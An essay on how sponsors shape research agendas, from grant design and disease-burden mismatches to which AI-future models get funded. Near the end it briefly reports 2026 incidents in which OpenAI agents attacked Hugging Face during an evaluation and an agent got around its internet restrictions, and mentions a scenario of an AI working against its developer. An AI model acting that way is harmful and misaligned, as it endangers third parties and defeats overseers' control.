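Funders often hope that larger or longer grants will make scientists more adventurous, but existing grants vary too little to test this well. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) therefore ran an experiment within a survey of professors at about 150 US institutions. They described a hypothetical grant that each professor could spend on any research, randomly varied its size and length, and asked how it would change the professor's work. The options were riskier projects, faster work, projects less related to current ones, larger versions of ongoing projects, and more accurate results.

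Realistic changes to a grant's design, in the range of 15% to 30%, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Professors with larger grants were more likely to expand their existing work, and those with smaller grants were more likely to try something less related. A sponsor who wants to open up a new subject might therefore do better with many small grants than with a few big ones, though the effect was small.

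Myers and Tham also estimated how researchers trade money against time. In their model, the value of a grant of *A* dollars lasting *D* years is roughly A^0.8 × D^0.2, so 1% more money is worth about as much as 4% more time. For a five-year grant of $1 million, an extra year is 20% more time, so a researcher would give up about 5% of the money, or $50,000, to get it. Researchers who need expensive equipment put even more weight on money. A funder that switches to longer, smaller grants will therefore attract different applicants, even if the switch changes nobody's research plans. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who applies more than what the winners do.

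The professors were answering a hypothetical question, and they may not know how a sudden windfall would change their plans. The grant also had no set topic, so the experiment shows how scientists respond to the structure of a grant, not to a sponsor's choice of subject.

### Entry against redirection

If established scientists are this hard to move, a funder will probably change a field mainly through the people in it, meaning who enters, who stays and who can afford staff. Suppose a field has 100 laboratories and 20 of them study a topic that the main funder favours. Five laboratories close each year, regardless of topic, and five new ones open. No established laboratory ever changes its subject, but the funder reserves most of its starting grants for the favoured topic, so 60% of newcomers take it up. After *n* years the topic's share is

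0.6 − 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ

which comes to 36% after ten years and 46% after twenty. The topic has more than doubled its share, although not one scientist has changed direction.

The money changed which questions the field studies, even though the funder only selected scientists who already liked the topic. Comparing these scientists' records before and after their first grant, as Holman and Bruner did for Morganroth, would correctly show selection in every individual case, but it would not show the agenda-setting that occurred across the field.

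The grant studies give this argument some support. In the 22 universities, the source of a researcher's money affected whether they remained in academia, and students and postdocs accounted for most of the fall in start-ups. Myers also cites research showing that when prominent scientists died early, scientists from neighbouring fields moved into their areas. Grants pay largely for people, so a funded laboratory trains more students in its subject, much as the funded researchers in Holman and Bruner's simulation passed on their methods.

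Other evidence complicates the idea that funding changes a field's topics by bringing in new people. Only about 20% of applicants to NIH calls were "new investigators", researchers who have not yet held a major NIH grant, compared with 26% in the open competitions. So the calls did not work by attracting unusual numbers of newcomers. Faculty accounted for the whole fall in publications after federal cuts, which is hard to explain by new entrants alone. Testing the idea would require measuring how much of a field's change in topic came from new people and how much from established researchers, and none of these studies did that.

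### Companies and charities

The money in these studies was mostly public. Myers and Tham's best comparison with a charity comes from an earlier study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation whose grants are larger, longer and less restrictive than the NIH's. The institute's scientists produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones, and were more likely to change the direction of their work. But it chooses leading scientists, and it is hard to say which feature of its grants made the difference.

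The high cost of getting scientists to change subjects is a barrier for a public agency trying to fill a gap in research, but often much less of one for a company that is content to leave the gap. The NIH's calls are partly meant to open up neglected subjects, and Myers's prices apply to scientists who must leave their own. A soda company that wants research on exercise can look for someone like Steven Blair, who had studied fitness for decades. It doesn't have to pay anyone to switch, and since closeness to a topic affects whether scientists apply much more than money does, a modest grant may be enough to attract a willing applicant.

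Switching topics may also cost less outside biomedicine. A researcher who studies social media needs data and a computer rather than laboratory animals, and could presumably change topics for far less than $4 million. If so, a technology company that offers data on one subject and withholds it on another could redirect established researchers, which the NIH's calls mostly can't do.

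## How to find the missing questions and adjust for them

Anyone who wants to know what a field has neglected needs a list of questions from outside the field's own papers, because reading published studies more carefully won't reveal the missing ones.

### Evidence gap maps

An *evidence gap map* is a table showing which studies exist on each question a decision depends on. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) explains how to make one for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social policy. The team lists interventions as rows and outcomes as columns, searches the literature as thoroughly as it would for a systematic review, and places each study in the matching cells. In a map of research on homelessness, for example, the cell where the addiction support row meets the housing stability column shows how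 many studies have tested whether such support helps people keep a home. The work usually takes six to twelve months, and the map does not show what the studies found.

The team should fix the map's rows and columns before it looks for gaps. Campbell, Tricco and colleagues (2023) warn in *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)* that reviewers who work without a framework decide for themselves what counts as a gap. Reviewers who are planning a study may be strongly inclined to find a gap that their own project would fill.

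But sponsors can also affect which rows a map includes. White and colleagues advise map-makers to consult the map's funder in particular and, where no accepted classification exists, to draw on funders' strategy documents. A map of tooth decay research based on the US dental institute's 1971 priorities would have had no row for eating less sugar, so that question would not have appeared even as an empty cell.

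Many empty cells in a map don't matter. White and colleagues recommend at most about 25 rows and 25 columns, or about 625 cells, and some combinations will interest no one. Their maps let users filter studies by design or region. A filter for sponsor would also be useful, because it would show which cells only one kind of sponsor had filled.

Missing comparisons between drugs are easier to list, because *n* drugs form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and each pair is a possible trial. *A simple formula for enumerating comparisons in trials and network meta-analysis* applies this count to five groups of six or eight treatments. It reports that trials had never directly compared about 42% of the pairs. But its counts of the missing pairs add up to 59 of 101, or 58%, so one of these figures is probably for the pairs that trials did compare.

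### Research against the burden of disease

Another way to find missing questions is to compare how much research each disease receives with how much harm it does. Researchers often measure this harm in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), which combine the years of life lost to early death with the years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, sorted 8.6 million articles from 1999 to 2021 into 16 groups of diseases and compared each group's share of articles with its share of DALYs. Cancer and neurological disorders had a larger share of articles than of DALYs, while cardiovascular disease and conditions of mothers and newborns had a smaller share.

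The overall mismatch between research and disease halved between 1999 and 2019 because the world's diseases changed, chiefly through a decline in infectious and other communicable diseases, while research barely shifted. When the researchers recalculated the mismatch with each disease's share of research held at its 1999 level, it fell almost exactly as much. When they instead held the disease shares constant and let research vary, it did not fall at all.

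Research with industry involvement responded no differently from other research, except in late-stage clinical trials, where the mismatch was larger and shrank more slowly. This fits the evidence that companies affect which trials get run, but it also suggests that most of the mismatch has other causes.

A public funder can produce the same pattern. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) compared the NIH's spending with the US burden of 26 diseases, using figures from 1994, 2004 and 2009 to 2019. On average, DALYs accounted for about 13% of the variation in funding between diseases, and deaths for about 6%. The comparison left out HIV, which received the most money relative to its burden and would have weakened the relationship further.

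Carter and Gevorkian are too quick to call the allocation inefficient. HIV research has contributed to treatments for hepatitis C, as they acknowledge, and a dollar may achieve more against a disease with a small burden than one with a large burden. Their account of Alzheimer's disease is more troubling. From 2016, politicians directed extra money worth about 5% of the NIH budget to Alzheimer's, although its share of the disease burden had not changed. Some researchers added mentions of Alzheimer's to grant applications that were barely related to it.

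### What patients and clinicians want studied

People who have or treat a disease can help rank research questions about it, since disease burden is no guide to choosing between two questions about the same disease. Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000), in *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, took this approach to osteoarthritis of the knee. Of the published and unpublished studies they found, 550 (59%) were about drugs and 238 (26%) were about surgery, leaving about 15% for everything else. They also surveyed what they called research consumers. Of 67 respondents, 24 (36%) put knee replacement first as a subject for research and 14 (21%) chose education and advice.

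The researchers had also held separate focus groups of patients, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners. Testing Treatments' *Questions that are important for patients* reports that all four groups wanted no more company trials comparing yet another anti-inflammatory drug with a placebo. *Consumer involvement in research is essential* (2000), the researchers' letter to the *BMJ*, adds that 112 people with the condition were using a wider range of treatments than the literature suggested.

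The mismatch is clear for drugs but not for surgery, because the 36% comes from only 67 respondents. The true figure could easily be anywhere from about 24% to 47%, and surgery's 26% share of the studies falls within that range.

The study helped to inspire the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on research priorities. Each partnership deals with one condition. It asks people what they would like research to answer, merges similar questions and removes any that an up-to-date systematic review has already answered. A public vote cuts the list to 30 or fewer, and a workshop then ranks the ten most important. Participants work in small groups that change between rounds, with neutral facilitators to prevent the professionals from dominating.

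*Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the first 14 partnerships' priorities with random samples of trials registered between 2003 and 2012 that recruited in the UK. The priorities included 126 treatments, the non-commercial trials 1,069 and the commercial trials 798. The table uses the corrected figures from the paper's erratum.

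| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Other, including exercise, psychological therapy, education and diet | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Drug companies test drugs, so the figure for commercial trials is unsurprising. But drugs also took up twice as large a share of non-commercial trials as of the priorities, even though no company was paying for those trials. Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions never occur to researchers, who rarely consult patients, and that drug trials are easier to design than trials of physical or psychological therapies.

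The method probably exaggerates the gap. The partnerships discard questions that reviews have already answered, and researchers have studied drugs most, so the partnerships will have discarded more questions about drugs. Crowe and colleagues also put priorities that named no treatment into the last row of the table. One of these was to find which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, and the answer might be a drug. The trials also seem to cover all conditions, not just the 14 that had partnerships.

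Matching studies to individual questions avoids some of these problems. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* compared research in leading journals, trial registries and the portfolios of major national funders with the ten priorities of patients on or nearing dialysis. Only about 20% of the research addressed any of the ten, and four received almost no attention.

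### How a reader should adjust

A doctor has to treat patients before anyone fills these gaps. How she should read the existing evidence depends on what the sponsor did.

A reader should give a result less weight if the sponsor influenced the research. Suppose she thinks a drug has an even chance of working. A sound trial finds a benefit 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't, so a positive result is 16 times as likely if the drug works and raises her probability that it does to 94%. Now suppose the researchers measured ten independent outcomes, only one of which the drug could improve, and reported whichever looked best. They would announce a success 87% of the time if the drug worked and 40% of the time if it did nothing, so their announcement should raise her probability only to 69%.

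If the sponsor only chose the question, the trial is sound, and a doctor should fully believe its answer to that question. If she discounts it anyway, her patients can miss out on effective drugs. Suppose she prescribes a drug only if she is at least 75% sure that it works, and she treats every company trial as if the researchers had picked the best of ten outcomes. Of 100 such drugs, 50 work. Sound trials will be positive for 40 of these and for two or three of the useless ones. Because she discounts the trials, each positive result makes her only 69% sure that the drug works, so she prescribes none of them. Her patients lose 40 effective drugs and avoid two or three useless ones. She also learns nothing about the trials that the companies didn't run.

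Usually she won't know which of these happened. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that the researchers picked their outcome, a positive result should bring her confidence to 87%. A risk-of-bias assessment can help her estimate that chance. *Conrad and Becker's "10 Criteria" Fall Short of Addressing Conflicts of Interest* defends a similar approach to research on chemical safety. It recommends vetting studies systematically and transparently, with funding recognised as a possible source of bias, and rejects excluding industry studies in advance. It concedes that this may not remove all of industry's influence.

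Selection needs a different correction. When sponsors have increased the number of papers that use one method, a reader should compare the methods instead of weighting every paper equally.

Unstudied questions are missing data, and she should keep her beliefs about them close to her prior. People often reason that if a product were harmful, someone would have noticed by now. That is a good argument only if someone looked. Suppose she gives a product a 30% chance of being harmful and finds no report of harm. Let *s* be the probability that somebody studied the harm, and suppose such a study would have detected and reported a real harm 80% of the time and never raised a false alarm. Her new probability of harm is then

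0.3 × (1 − 0.8*s*) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − 0.8*s*) + 0.7]

| Chance that somebody studied the harm | Probability of harm after finding no report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 8% |

Forty sound papers on the product's benefits don't change *s*, so they shouldn't make her think it less harmful.

Sometimes the absence of a study is itself a reason for suspicion. Consider a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is harmful. If the company would avoid studying the harm 90% of the time when the product is harmful and 60% of the time when it is safe, the absence of a company study should raise her estimate to 39%. This applies only if the company has some idea of the answer. If it avoids such studies equally often in both cases, her estimate should stay at 30%.

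Findings on one question can also give a reader good reason to change her mind about another. For example, evidence that sedentary living causes obesity lowers the probability that soda does. But she should use the number of papers on a topic only to judge how precisely they answer their own question. Fifty sound studies of exercise will estimate its effect better than five, but they don't make the effect larger, and the ratio of exercise papers to soda papers mostly reflects who had money to fund research.

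### Remedies and the evidence for them

Medicine's usual remedy is to require researchers to disclose who paid them. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025), a scoping review in *Research Integrity and Peer Review*, screened 6,385 articles published since 2009 and included 81 empirical studies of policies on industry sponsorship of drug and device research. Most were about disclosure. Thirty-four surveyed whether journals and other institutions had policies, and only 16 assessed the policies' effects.

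Compliance with disclosure rules did not clearly improve over time. When researchers checked authors' declarations against other records, such as payments reported by companies, the share that matched completely ranged from 1% to 94%. Many doctors say they take disclosures into account, but experiments find little sign that they do. Obstetricians and gynaecologists said that clinicians should discount claims from researchers with conflicts of interest, yet members of the same group did not in a randomised simulation. A trial with French general practitioners found no evidence that disclosure affected their confidence in an abstract's conclusions.

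Doctors are right not to discount a sponsored study if it is sound. Disclosing who paid for a study doesn't counter agenda-setting, because readers can't learn from it which studies nobody ran. Outsiders still need these disclosures to count topics by sponsor.

A more direct remedy is to have companies pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the questions. The scoping review suggests that more countries could copy Italy, which taxes drug companies to fund public-interest research, but it doesn't present this as a tested solution. The fund's design would matter, since even the tobacco industry's research council had outside scientists approve its ordinary grants.

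Crowe and colleagues describe a study of randomised trials that non-commercial British funders supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the charities mostly responded to researchers' own proposals, and their trials were mainly about drugs, cancer and cardiovascular disease. Health departments and the National Health Service mostly chose the question first and then invited proposals, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and illness. The two groups of funders differ in other ways, so commissioning may not explain the whole difference. But the study suggests that a common fund that waited for proposals would still favour the topics researchers usually propose, even with no company involved.

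Regulators could also require a company to test a new drug against the best existing one, which would provide a comparison that no company wants to fund. The evidence in the 2025 review is almost all about disclosure and does not show how well such a rule would work. Companies could comply and still choose a poor dose of the rival drug, so regulators would probably have to specify the dose as well. The rule would also make trials larger and more expensive, which might discourage companies from developing drugs that are only slightly better.

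Priority-setting partnerships have had some successes. After the asthma partnership, a funder paid for a randomised trial of breathing exercises. The chair of a national respiratory research group said that the extent of support for this topic would otherwise never have been identified. Several charities also commissioned work on questions from their partnerships' lists. But Crowe and colleagues report that some partnerships attracted much more research than others, and these individual cases don't show how many of the trials would have happened anyway.

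Research agendas can change quickly when the need is obvious, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis accounted for 3% of disease research in 2019 and for 12% to 14% in the next two years, according to Schmallenbach and colleagues. Few neglected questions will ever be that urgent and that well funded.

### Slanted by what standard

A critic can object that no research agenda is neutral. The people who make an evidence map choose its rows, DALYs depend on how one weighs a disability against a death, and a workshop's priorities depend on who attends. Calling sponsored research slanted therefore requires some idea of what unslanted research would look like.

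The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a standard called *well-ordered science*. Science is well-ordered if its actual agenda matches the one people would choose through a certain procedure, even if nobody ever carries it out. *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the procedure. People with different preferences learn about the subject and about one another's needs, revise their wishes and try to reach a consensus on which problems matter most. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success, a disinterested arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the deliberators vote. According to a review of his book in American Scientist, Kitcher calls the present arrangement, in which scientists and those who pay them decide together, "external elitism".

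Critics complained that this gives policymakers no guidance. Kitcher replied that they were confusing an ideal with the means of reaching it. In *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, Larroulet Philippi argues that this reply doesn't solve the problem. Larroulet Philippi explains in a conference abstract that nobody can know what the ideal deliberators would decide, so nobody can measure an actual agenda against their decision.

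Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, rejects Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science, saying that neither the traditional arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own reasons support it. *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* argues that Kitcher's proposal overlooks how much the organisation of science has changed in recent decades, which limits its use as a guide to commercialised research.

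Larroulet Philippi's objection is a good one against anyone who claims to know the ideal mix of obesity research, but it is weaker against comparisons between two specific agendas. Someone can think the dental institute's 1967 priorities, which included changing people's diets, were better than its 1971 priorities without knowing what the perfect dental research programme would be. A reader can also base her standard on the decision she faces. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs a comparison of them, and she can say that it is missing without a theory of what science as a whole should study.

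Sponsors may spend their own money as they like, but their trials can also use patients and specialists that other studies need. Chalmers (2000), in *A patient-led good controlled trials guide*, accepts that alliances between industry, researchers and patients sometimes benefit both shareholders and patients. He argues that they also reduce the capacity for studies that matter to patients but have no commercial interest. For example, if a group of clinics sees 200 eligible patients a year and company trials enrol 150 of them, another trial that needs 400 patients will take eight years to recruit them instead of two. The argument is weaker for research that doesn't compete for patients or specialists, such as an analysis of existing records. In either case, others need not treat the questions a company chooses as a fair sample of those worth studying.

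Finally, sponsors fill one another's gaps to some extent. *The State of Infectious Diseases Clinical Trials* reports that 26% of NIH-funded studies focused on behavioural interventions, compared with less than 1% of industry-funded studies. In Crowe and colleagues' samples, treatments such as exercise and psychological therapy made up 32% of the treatments in non-commercial trials and 3% of those in commercial ones. However, this division of labour can leave gaps of its own. In the children's trials that Dunn and colleagues examined, 61 of the 84 drugs were studied only by industry or only by other sponsors. Together the sponsors covered more drugs, but a doctor choosing between a drug tested only by companies and one tested only by universities would have had no trial comparing the two.

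## Which AI futures get modeled, and who pays

People who plan for advanced AI have to rely partly on models of possible futures. A model works out the consequences of a scenario without necessarily estimating how likely that scenario is. Sponsors could therefore slant a collection of models by paying researchers to model some futures and not others.

### The main models and their sponsors

Much of the early work came from one charity, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Two of its staff wrote long reports. Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI system that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Tom Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of human cognitive work to all of it.

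*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is about output and wages as machines take over harder and harder tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, links a model of AI development to a model of the world economy. *AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, is a detailed story of how AGI might arrive within a few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI that helps with AI research could make progress speed up by itself.

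Other groups ask a wider range of people or describe a wider range of futures. The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and experienced forecasters for probabilities. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the UK's Government Office for Science have each written several scenarios for 2030.

| Work | Who paid for it or employed its authors | Question | Output | Held fixed or left out |
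|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Open Philanthropy | When will someone be able to afford transformative AI? | A probability for each year | What happens afterwards |
| Davidson | Open Philanthropy | How fast will AI go from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them? | Years between the two points | Accidents and political responses |
| Korinek and Suh | Korinek works at the University of Virginia and the Centre for the Governance of AI | What happens to output and wages as automation spreads? | Output and wages | The pace of AI progress, which each scenario assumes |
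| GATE | Epoch AI, funded mostly by Coefficient Giving | How will automation by AI affect the economy? | Growth, consumption, investment, share of tasks automated | Wages, prices, competition, rules that reserve jobs for people |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project, funded mostly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors | How might AGI arrive, and how would people respond? | A dated story with two endings | A later arrival of AGI |
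| Cunningham and colleagues | METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities | Could AI progress accelerate without more staff or computing power? | Whether feedback exceeds a threshold | Growth in outside inputs, political limits |
| Forecasting Research Institute panels | Coefficient Giving is a major donor | What do experts and forecasters expect? | Probabilities and dates | The steps from cause to effect |
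| OECD scenarios | Member governments | How far might AI abilities advance by 2030? | Four described futures | Effects on growth and wages |
| UK scenarios | UK government | What risks might AI pose by 2030? | Five described futures | Numerical probabilities |

Korinek's row doesn't show who paid for his paper with Suh. He lists the Centre for the Governance of AI among his affiliations, and Open Philanthropy has funded the centre, but a grant to an institution doesn't show that the donor backed a particular paper.

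The money behind GATE is easier to trace, because Epoch AI publishes a list of its larger donations. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts, or about 96%. Almost half of Coefficient Giving's money arrived in October 2026, but its share was already about 90% when GATE came out in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, an older version of the list, shows the same early grants under the name Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations, so Coefficient Giving's share of total income is lower than its share of donations. Epoch AI doesn't state how much most of these organisations paid.

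Most of these grants were for general support, so the charity didn't need to choose GATE as a topic. Epoch AI also says that before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence. That independence protects its findings from influence but can't rule out selection, because a charity that expects AI to transform the world will probably support a research group that takes the possibility seriously.

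The people who build these models also form a small community. Basil Halperin has co-written work with Cunningham, and with Davidson and Korinek on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Korinek commented on Cunningham's paper and gave feedback on GATE. Anson Ho helped build GATE and later commented on Cunningham's paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, also gave feedback on GATE. He has described Forethought, the research institute where Davidson now works, as a kind of successor to the Open Philanthropy team that investigated such questions.

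Overlaps like these occur in any specialised field and don't suggest misconduct. But models by people who read one another's drafts provide less independent evidence than the same number of models by strangers. A funder who supported a few members of this community early on could have affected many later papers without commissioning them.

Calls for proposals are more direct evidence of what funders want. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, is launching a fund for work on transformative AI. The fund focuses on technical safety and governance and also supports related fields such as forecasting. It accepts proposals on other implications, such as how people might flourish, but EA Funds expects these to be a small minority of grants. According to the *Transformative AI Fund* page, most grants aim to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, and grants typically range from $10,000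 to $150,000.

A call like this attracts researchers who think AI could soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, even though it doesn't require applicants to predict fast progress. This is because someone who expects AI to matter about as much as spreadsheets has little to propose. Open Philanthropy has also issued broader calls. In 2023 it invited proposals to study the real-world effects of language models, including effects that were already observable.

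### Assumptions that decide the answer

Two models of the same future can disagree completely because of one assumption about how tasks fit together. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, growth becomes so explosive that the model reaches a singularity, the point at which output would become infinite. The World Commerce Review column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives 13% automation as the threshold for fully explosive growth, with the caveat that the figure depends on simplifying assumptions.

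The column's most important assumption is that no human task can hold back the rest of the economy. Suppose AI takes over 13% of tasks and does a thousand times as much work on them, while people do the other 87% as before. Under this assumption, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5. With a million times as much AI work, output would rise about sixfold, with no upper limit as AI work increases.

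GATE assumes that tasks complement one another, so people's slower work limits total output. With its default setting, output in the same example can never rise by more than about 24%, however much work AI does. (The limit is a factor of 0.87 raised to the power −1/0.65.) Users can change how strongly tasks depend on one another, but they can't choose the column's assumption. The column agrees that bottlenecks matter but argues that AI can stay ahead of them if it takes over new tasks quickly enough.

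The modellers at Epoch AI depended heavily on funding from a charity that worries about very fast AI progress, yet they ruled out the assumption most favourable to explosive growth. This is some evidence that sponsors' concerns do not simply dictate modelling assumptions.

Cunningham and colleagues make their assumptions unusually easy to check. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power for training. It occurs if

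(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the return to research as 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines scores on many tests, and estimate the third term as about 6.5, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. The second term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%.

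If each index point raises research productivity by 9%, each round of feedback is smaller than the one before. If a company does 10% more research, its algorithms eventually become about 10% more efficient, which raises the index by 0.65 points and makes research about 5.9% more productive. The next round adds 3.4%, the one after that 2%, and the total gain, including the initial 10%, levels off at about 24%. If each point raised productivity by 16% instead, every round would be larger than the last.

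The conclusion that there is no such acceleration yet is fragile. One estimate that Cunningham and his co-authors cite puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at ten times a year, not three. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If instead research effort has grown fivefold a year rather than threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. Changing one number at a time is crude, since the estimates are probably related, but the answer depends on quantities that only AI companies can measure well.

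Some of those quantities are unavailable. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research budgets that companies spend running AI models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort is now growing faster than the calculation assumes. The paper lists figures that companies could publish. Until they do, the companies partly determine which questions about AI progress outsiders can answer, much as social media companies do with data about their users.

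METR (2026), which employs two of the paper's authors, says it cares about this question because it wants to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, as part of assessing their risks. It says it has also studied how slower growth in computing power might slow progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), from the same month as Cunningham's paper, addresses the same question. It defines a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. If the number is above 1, improvements in AI compound from one development cycle to the next.

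### Futures with few models

Slow adoption does get modeled. One UK scenario is called "AI Disappoints", and the OECD's set includes futures in which progress stalls or slows by 2030. The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist. *Will AI transform economic growth?*, the page for a podcast with Korinek, explains that Acemoglu multiplied the share of jobs AI is likely to affect by the fraction of tasks it could do in them and by the productivity gain per task, which gave about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Korinek replies that this reasonably described AI in 2024 but left out later improvements and the feedback from using AI in AI research.

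Evidence from businesses gives modellers good reason to keep studying slow adoption. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

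GATE can represent gradual automation, because a user can increase the computing power needed to go from automating some tasks to automating all of them. It is less useful for studying who gains. It calculates the choices of a single planner who maximises the consumption of one representative person, so it can't show some people getting richer at others' expense. It also has no wages or interest rates, so it can't show how income would divide between workers and owners. In GATE, people whose jobs disappear either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the workforce for good.

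Korinek and Suh do model part of the distribution, the division between labour and capital, but not the division between countries or between AI companies and their customers. In their scenarios, wages may keep rising if there are always harder tasks for people to do. If AI can eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they may fall earlier if automation spreads faster than companies can build up capital. Cunningham and colleagues treat the share of AI's value that its developers capture as still needing better measurement.

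In some models, regulation is something the user imposes from outside. In GATE, a user can cap the size of training runs or tax computer hardware. The developers also list rules that would reserve certain jobs, such as lawyer and judge, for people, but leave them for a future version. Cunningham and colleagues say political and regulatory limits could substantially slow deployment, but their equation has no term for them.

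None of the economic models in the table has a variable for the chance that an AI system does serious damage. GATE's planner values consumption, which AI raises, so without that risk the planner never has a reason to stop investing in AI. GATE has an optional add-on for the benefits of AI research that spill over to the rest of society, but nothing comparable for harm from accidents.

This leaves out the kind of events that happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

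A two-week pause would barely affect the results of most models, because a smooth growth curve would reach each point two weeks later. GATE calculates in one-year steps, so it couldn't show so short a delay. A long pause would matter a great deal, and a user could simulate one by capping training runs. But the planner in GATE's basic version knows the whole future in advance, so it would rearrange its investments years before the cap, whereas real companies would have to respond to a surprise. An optional add-on lets the planner be uncertain about how much computing power automation needs, but not about whether an accident will happen or a government will intervene.

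At least one scenario from before 2026, the story in *AI 2027*, did include a decision of this kind. It splits into two endings when the leading company discovers signs that its newest AI is working against it. In one ending the company races on, and in the other it slows down. The quantitative models had no way to produce a pause after such a discovery.

A team's own interests may shape which future it writes about next as much as its donors' interests do. In a funding appeal, the AI Futures Project gave a 50% to 75% chance that it would prioritise an "endorsed" ending, in which the US government responds wisely, along with a guide to policy. It gave a 25% to 50% chance to new endings. One of these had AGI arriving later, which the team wanted because it wasn't confident that AGI would come by 2027. By September 2025 the project had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing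 Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. Its second major publication, *AI 2040*, sets out what the team thinks should happen, according to the project's description on a donation site.

### Economists inside AI companies

AI companies also do their own economic research. They have the best records of how people use their products, and some of the strongest reasons to care how the results look.

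In October 2024 OpenAI broke up the team that worked on readiness for AGI. Fortune (2024) reports that its economic research group moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The move could have given the economists more resources or brought them closer to the company's commercial interests, but the reorganisation alone doesn't show which.

Late in 2025, WIRED reported that an economic researcher had left OpenAI, complaining that the team's work was drifting towards advocacy, and that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team's rigorous analysis helped policymakers and the public understand how people were using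 AI.

In an internal message, Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, said he didn't mean that the company should avoid talking about hard subjects. Because OpenAI puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Kwon may have wanted staff to propose solutions along with bad news, or he may have wanted less bad news.

It was influence if OpenAI withheld finished studies because of their findings, and agenda-setting if it steered its economists away from job losses and towards how people use ChatGPT. The public accounts establish neither. The team's expansion doesn't rule out agenda-setting, since a company can hire more economists and still narrow their questions. A list of the projects the team proposed, showing which ones managers turned down, would be much better evidence than the number of staff.

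Anthropic has published regular reports since 2025 on the tasks people use its model Claude for, and has offered outside researchers grants of up to $50,000 to study AI's effects on the economy. Unlike a soda company that pays only for studies of exercise, it funds some questions whose answers could embarrass it, such as what happens to workers. But usage records are more informative about what customers do with AI than about people who lost work because of it, since a worker replaced by a chatbot may never appear in them.

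Companies can also draw attention to a possible AI future by writing about it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses systems that could build their own successors. Anthropic says such systems could bring enormous good but also increase the risk of losing control. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the term "recursive self-improvement" spread on social media after Anthropic published a report on AI and its engineers' productivity.

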